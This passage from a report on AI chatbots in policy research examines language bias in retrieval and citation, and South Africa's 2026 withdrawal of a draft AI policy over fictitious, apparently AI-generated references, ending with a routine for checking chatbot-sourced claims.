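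Only 5.8 per cent of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify came from the model staying in the language of the question or defaulting to English. In 22.2 per cent, the model switched to a language that didn't help, and in 37.8 per cent it searched in some of the necessary languages but not all. Most of the other errors came after the model had searched in the right languages.

This is good evidence that current models will switch from English to another language when they must. Choosing the language should be easier for a question about Chinese AI policy than for these puzzles, because Chinese is the obvious choice. But the puzzles can't be solved in English, because the hidden clues have no English names, while a model can almost always find some English answer to a question about China, so it has less need to keep searching.

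### Which sources reach the answer

A chatbot may not use a Chinese document even when its search finds one. Many systems first collect a lot of passages, then use a smaller model, called a reranker, to pick the few that the chatbot reads. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *All Languages Matter*, using Wikipedia passages in 13 languages. The system collected 50 passages for each question, and the reranker chose five. Well over half of those chosen were in English or the language of the question.

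Wang and colleagues sorted the same 50 passages by language to see what the reranker had left out. They had the model answer from each language group separately and kept the best answer. The score was the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 29.2 to 47.9 on questions in Japanese, from 25.5 to 41.0 in Korean and from 21.7 to 33.8 in Chinese.

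These gains are an upper limit, since the researchers needed the correct answer to know which attempt was best. They still show that useful passages were often among the 50 but didn't reach the model.

The chatbot may also favour some languages when it cites documents. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open-weight models an English question, several documents and a sentence that one of the documents supported. The models had to name that document. The researchers then translated only the supporting document.

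Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 85.9 per cent of the time when the document was in English, 74.1 per cent when it was in Chinese and 69.2 per cent when it was in Korean. All six models did worse in every other language than in English. In a second test, with one relevant and one irrelevant document, the models cited the irrelevant one more often when it was in English and the relevant one was in another language.

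The models may simply be worse at matching an English sentence to a Korean document than to an English one, although the title suggests favouritism. When the question was in another language, they tended to cite documents in that language more accurately, so English had no fixed advantage. An analyst who wants Chinese sources could therefore benefit from asking in Chinese.

Commercial products vary, and the evidence about them is less rigorous. Search Engine Journal reports that Peec AI, a company that sells data on AI search, analysed more than 10 million prompts. When people wrote to ChatGPT in a language other than English, 43 per cent of its background searches were in English. Search Engine Land found that ChatGPT clearly over-cited English pages, but that this tendency was mostly absent in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI search products.

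*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that nine of the ten websites that chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although four of the six regions studied involved other languages. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

*Sources of Truth* (2026) tested mental health questions in seven languages, with more mixed results. For Japanese and Spanish combined, 38 per cent of citations led to national web domains, such as .jp. However, ChatGPT gave no sources for 23 per cent of its answers in Japanese.

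### How the English-language picture returns

None of these retrieval studies tested questions about AI policy, but together they suggest how a model could answer wrongly even when the original document is freely available online. The analyst might ask in English what Chinese institutions think about losing control of AI. One relevant source is the Chinese report by the state think tank CAICT, which focuses less on loss of control than on risks to industrial use.

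The chatbot's English search is likely to return coverage of Xi's speech, the warnings of Chinese scientists and Western commentary on both. If the results include CAICT's report, a reranker may drop it in favour of English pages. If the report is kept, the model may still be worse at connecting it to an English sentence than it would be with an English source. The English commentary has a small advantage at each step, so the answer ends up close to what an English-only reader already knew.

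If such an answer missed CAICT's view and the order of the regulator's 31 risks, it would cover at most 6 of the 8 items in the source key (0.75), even though every claim in it could be true and have a working link. The links would make the answer look well researched, and readers couldn't detect the gap from the answer alone.

Official English translations only partly solve the problem, because the chatbot then relies on the translator's choices, such as whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". The analyst can instead give the chatbot the document's Chinese title, tell it to open the original, and ask for the key sentences in Chinese with an English translation. Even someone who reads no Chinese can then search the original page for the quoted characters. This catches invented quotations, but only someone who reads Chinese can tell whether the chatbot chose the right passage.

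## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy and the use of models in policy work

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its first draft of a national AI policy because several sources in its reference list did not exist. A language model had probably invented them, and nobody in the department, the minister's office or the Cabinet had noticed.

### The draft and its references

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April. The Cabinet had already approved it, and the public had until 10 June to comment. The draft proposes seven new bodies, including an AI ethics board, a safety institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Its reference list has 67 entries.

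On 25 April, a South African news site reported that at least six of these entries were fictitious. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) describes five of them. One was an article on legal frameworks for AI in South Africa, by "Burman" and "Sewpersadh", supposedly in volume 41 of the South African Journal of Philosophy. The journal is real, but its managing editor told News24 that it had never published the article or anything by an author called Burman. Another entry cited the "AI Policy Journal", but News24 found no evidence that this journal exists.

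The six fictitious entries are about 9 per cent of the 67 on the list, but this figure understates the problem because 28 of the entries in the Gazette are comments that companies, public bodies and individuals had sent the department on an earlier framework. If all six are among the other 39 entries, they make up about 15 per cent of the articles, books and reports listed.

When News24 asked for an explanation, the department said the draft had "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect its substance. The minister, Solly Malatsi, disagreed and withdrew the draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government's news agency SAnews, quotes his statement that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he thought the most plausible explanation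 was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

### What has happened since

A month later, Malatsi told members of parliament that his team had not verified the references one by one. The department also had no system for detecting AI use that its staff did not disclose. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the department's director-general said officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. The department had suspended two officials while it investigated, and some members worried that the officials would become scapegoats. Channel Africa reports that internal checks had raised no concerns before News24's report.

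The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and the minister made it official in a Gazette notice dated 12 June. The country's science academy, ASSAf (2026), whose comments are the first entry in the reference list, called for more transparency and expert oversight. ITWeb reports that the department will write the new version, with advice from a panel of outside experts.

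The timetable for the new draft has slipped. In May, the department planned to send it to the Cabinet by November 2026 and open it for public comment in January 2027. By late October, the department was aiming for the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November, officials told a parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. As of early December 2026, South Africa still has no national AI policy.

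### How far the case carries

The case is good evidence that fictitious sources can pass a government's review, even in a department that works on AI. It doesn't show that a model wrote the policy. The director-general confirmed only that officials had used ChatGPT for editing, and the department had not finished its investigation at the time.

The case also doesn't show a model misreporting another country's position. The five articles that News24 describes are all supposedly about South Africa or Africa. When the draft discusses AI policy abroad, it correctly says that the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and regulates high-risk ones more strictly, but it gives no source. The only EU document in the reference list is a European Commission white paper from 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the act. The white paper would pass a check for fictitious references, but readers couldn't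 learn from it what the act requires.

It is also unclear how much the five fictitious articles influenced the draft's proposals. None of the 24 footnotes in the first four chapters cites them, and the department may have been right that the proposals would stay the same without them. But the draft describes its process as "evidence-based", and readers can't easily tell which proposals had evidence behind them. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped News24 check the references, expected doubts to spread to the whole document.

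### Errors that are harder to catch

A fictitious reference is fairly easy to catch because the checker only has to find out whether the source exists. News24's reporters could look up a journal, volume and page number without being experts in AI law. Software can do some of this too. Techdirt reports that a program built by the researcher Damien Charlotin flagged at least four references in the draft. Some real documents are hard to find online, though, and News24 could not establish exactly how many entries were fictitious.

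Invented references often get past a quick reading because they look right. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* points out that models predict what a citation should look like instead of looking it up. It also cites a study in Nature that found possibly invented citations in 2.6 per cent of academic papers from 2025, up from 0.3 per cent the year before. Many models also answer when they should admit ignorance, as the four tested on 35,880 governance questions almost always did.

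Checking the title and link won't reveal that a model has summarised a real document wrongly. The checker has to read the relevant passage, perhaps in Chinese or Korean, and decide whether the summary is fair. This can take judgement, since even AI safety researchers disagreed with one another, and with the models, about how similar two policy documents were. A one-sided account is even harder to check, because every sentence in it may be true and the checker has to know which positions are missing.

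| Error | What the checker needs | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious reference | A catalogue, or a reply from the journal | Lower precision |
| Real source, wrong summary | The original passage and someone who can read it | Lower precision, if the scorer reads the passage |
| True but one-sided account | Knowledge of the other positions | Lower coverage, with no effect on precision |

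Press coverage of the South African case contains errors of the second kind. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the draft justified its risk categories by citing "Müller Schmidt 2024" in a European law journal, but the reference list in the Gazette has no such entry. The Next Web dates the withdrawal to 27 April, a day late, and says the journals were real, although at least one apparently was not. Both articles get the main story right. A chatbot that repeated these errors could cite a real article for each, so a check for fictitious references would miss them.

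### From a briefing to a decision

In a hypothetical example, a government official preparing for talks with China about testing advanced AI asks a chatbot whether Chinese companies must attack their own models before release to find faults. The chatbot answers that China requires this and links to the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. The document is real, and the companies do promise such tests in it, but the commitments are voluntary. The official writes in a briefing that Chinese law requires the tests. A supervisor opens the link, sees a title that fits and approves the briefing.

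At the talks, the delegation believes both countries have similar laws, so it accepts a clause in which each side promises to keep its existing testing requirements. Its own government now has to keep a law on testing for dangerous faults, while China only has to keep the tests its regulator actually requires, which begin with political content. The Chinese negotiators may never learn of the delegation's mistake, because the clause's wording seems reasonable to them.

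The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, because the same regulator is responsible for both the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework and the standards that companies have to meet. If the briefing described the standards as voluntary too, the delegation might offer a concession in return for testing that China already requires.

More reviewers don't necessarily help. If three people review the briefing and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the error, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if they all rely on the link and none reads the document, they will miss it every time. Something similar seems to have happened in South Africa, where several rounds of review all left out the same check.

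A lawyer or an embassy might well correct the briefing, and ministers seldom rely on one document. There appears to be no public record of a model's error about another country's AI policy changing a decision, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because governments rarely publish their briefings.

### Language, data and judgement

Even when a briefing is accurate, someone has to judge what the facts mean. Messingschlager, a historian of modern China, argues in *Lost in translation* that Western governments misread China despite having many Mandarin speakers and AI translators. He defines competence as data plus language, and expertise as context plus judgement. A competent analyst notices that Chinese local governments are running up debt, while an expert remembers that similar pressures disrupted reforms in 1988 and can judge whether the new debt is a passing problem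 or a threat to the regime.

Messingschlager's main example is "common prosperity" (共同富裕), the slogan of a campaign that Xi launched in 2021. Western media ran headlines announcing a "Maoist turn", while Chinese officials said the policy did not mean equal incomes or robbing the rich. Messingschlager thinks automated translation misses the tone and historical allusions that Chinese politicians use to signal their intentions. He doesn't test this claim, but Xi's promise to keep AI "controllable" is consistent with it. That translation is correct but doesn't convey the word's older uses in Chinese policy.

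The best defence of using models in policy work is that they let analysts read far more original text than before. In the project that sorted Chinese government documents by how firmly they instruct local officials, each specialist labelled about 500 paragraphs a week. At that rate, one person would need about 127 years to label the 3.3 million paragraphs that the model did. Without a chatbot, an analyst who reads no Chinese would often rely on the few documents that exist in English rather than talk to an expert.

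Messingschlager's example partly supports this reply. Chinese officials had explained the slogan publicly, so an analyst who used a model to collect their explanations might have doubted the headlines. But official explanations don't prove what a government intends. Messingschlager also points out that Western governments were slow to notice China's drive to make its own semiconductors, even though signs of it had long appeared in Chinese sources and they had staff who could read them.

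### A checking routine

An analyst can catch many of these errors in four steps:

1. Open every document that the answer cites. For a journal article, check the contents page of the issue, because the name of a real journal proves nothing. This would have exposed the article by "Burman" and "Sewpersadh". Remove any claim whose source can't be found.
2. Find the passage in the original language that supports each important claim, for example by searching the document for a sentence that the chatbot quotes. This catches real sources that don't support the claim, such as a white paper from 2020 cited for what a later law requires.
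3. Record who is speaking, the date, and whether the text is binding and still in force. This catches the hypothetical briefing's mistake about the voluntary commitments. It also keeps an analyst from describing South Africa's compensation fund as government policy, since the fund comes from a withdrawn draft. If every speaker on the list is a government body, the account is probably one-sided.
4. Ask someone who reads the language to check the terms on which the conclusion turns. In the hypothetical briefing, the key word is *chengnuo* (承诺), "promise" or "commitment", which is in the Chinese title of the companies' document. If this person also knows the country's politics, ask what the account leaves out.
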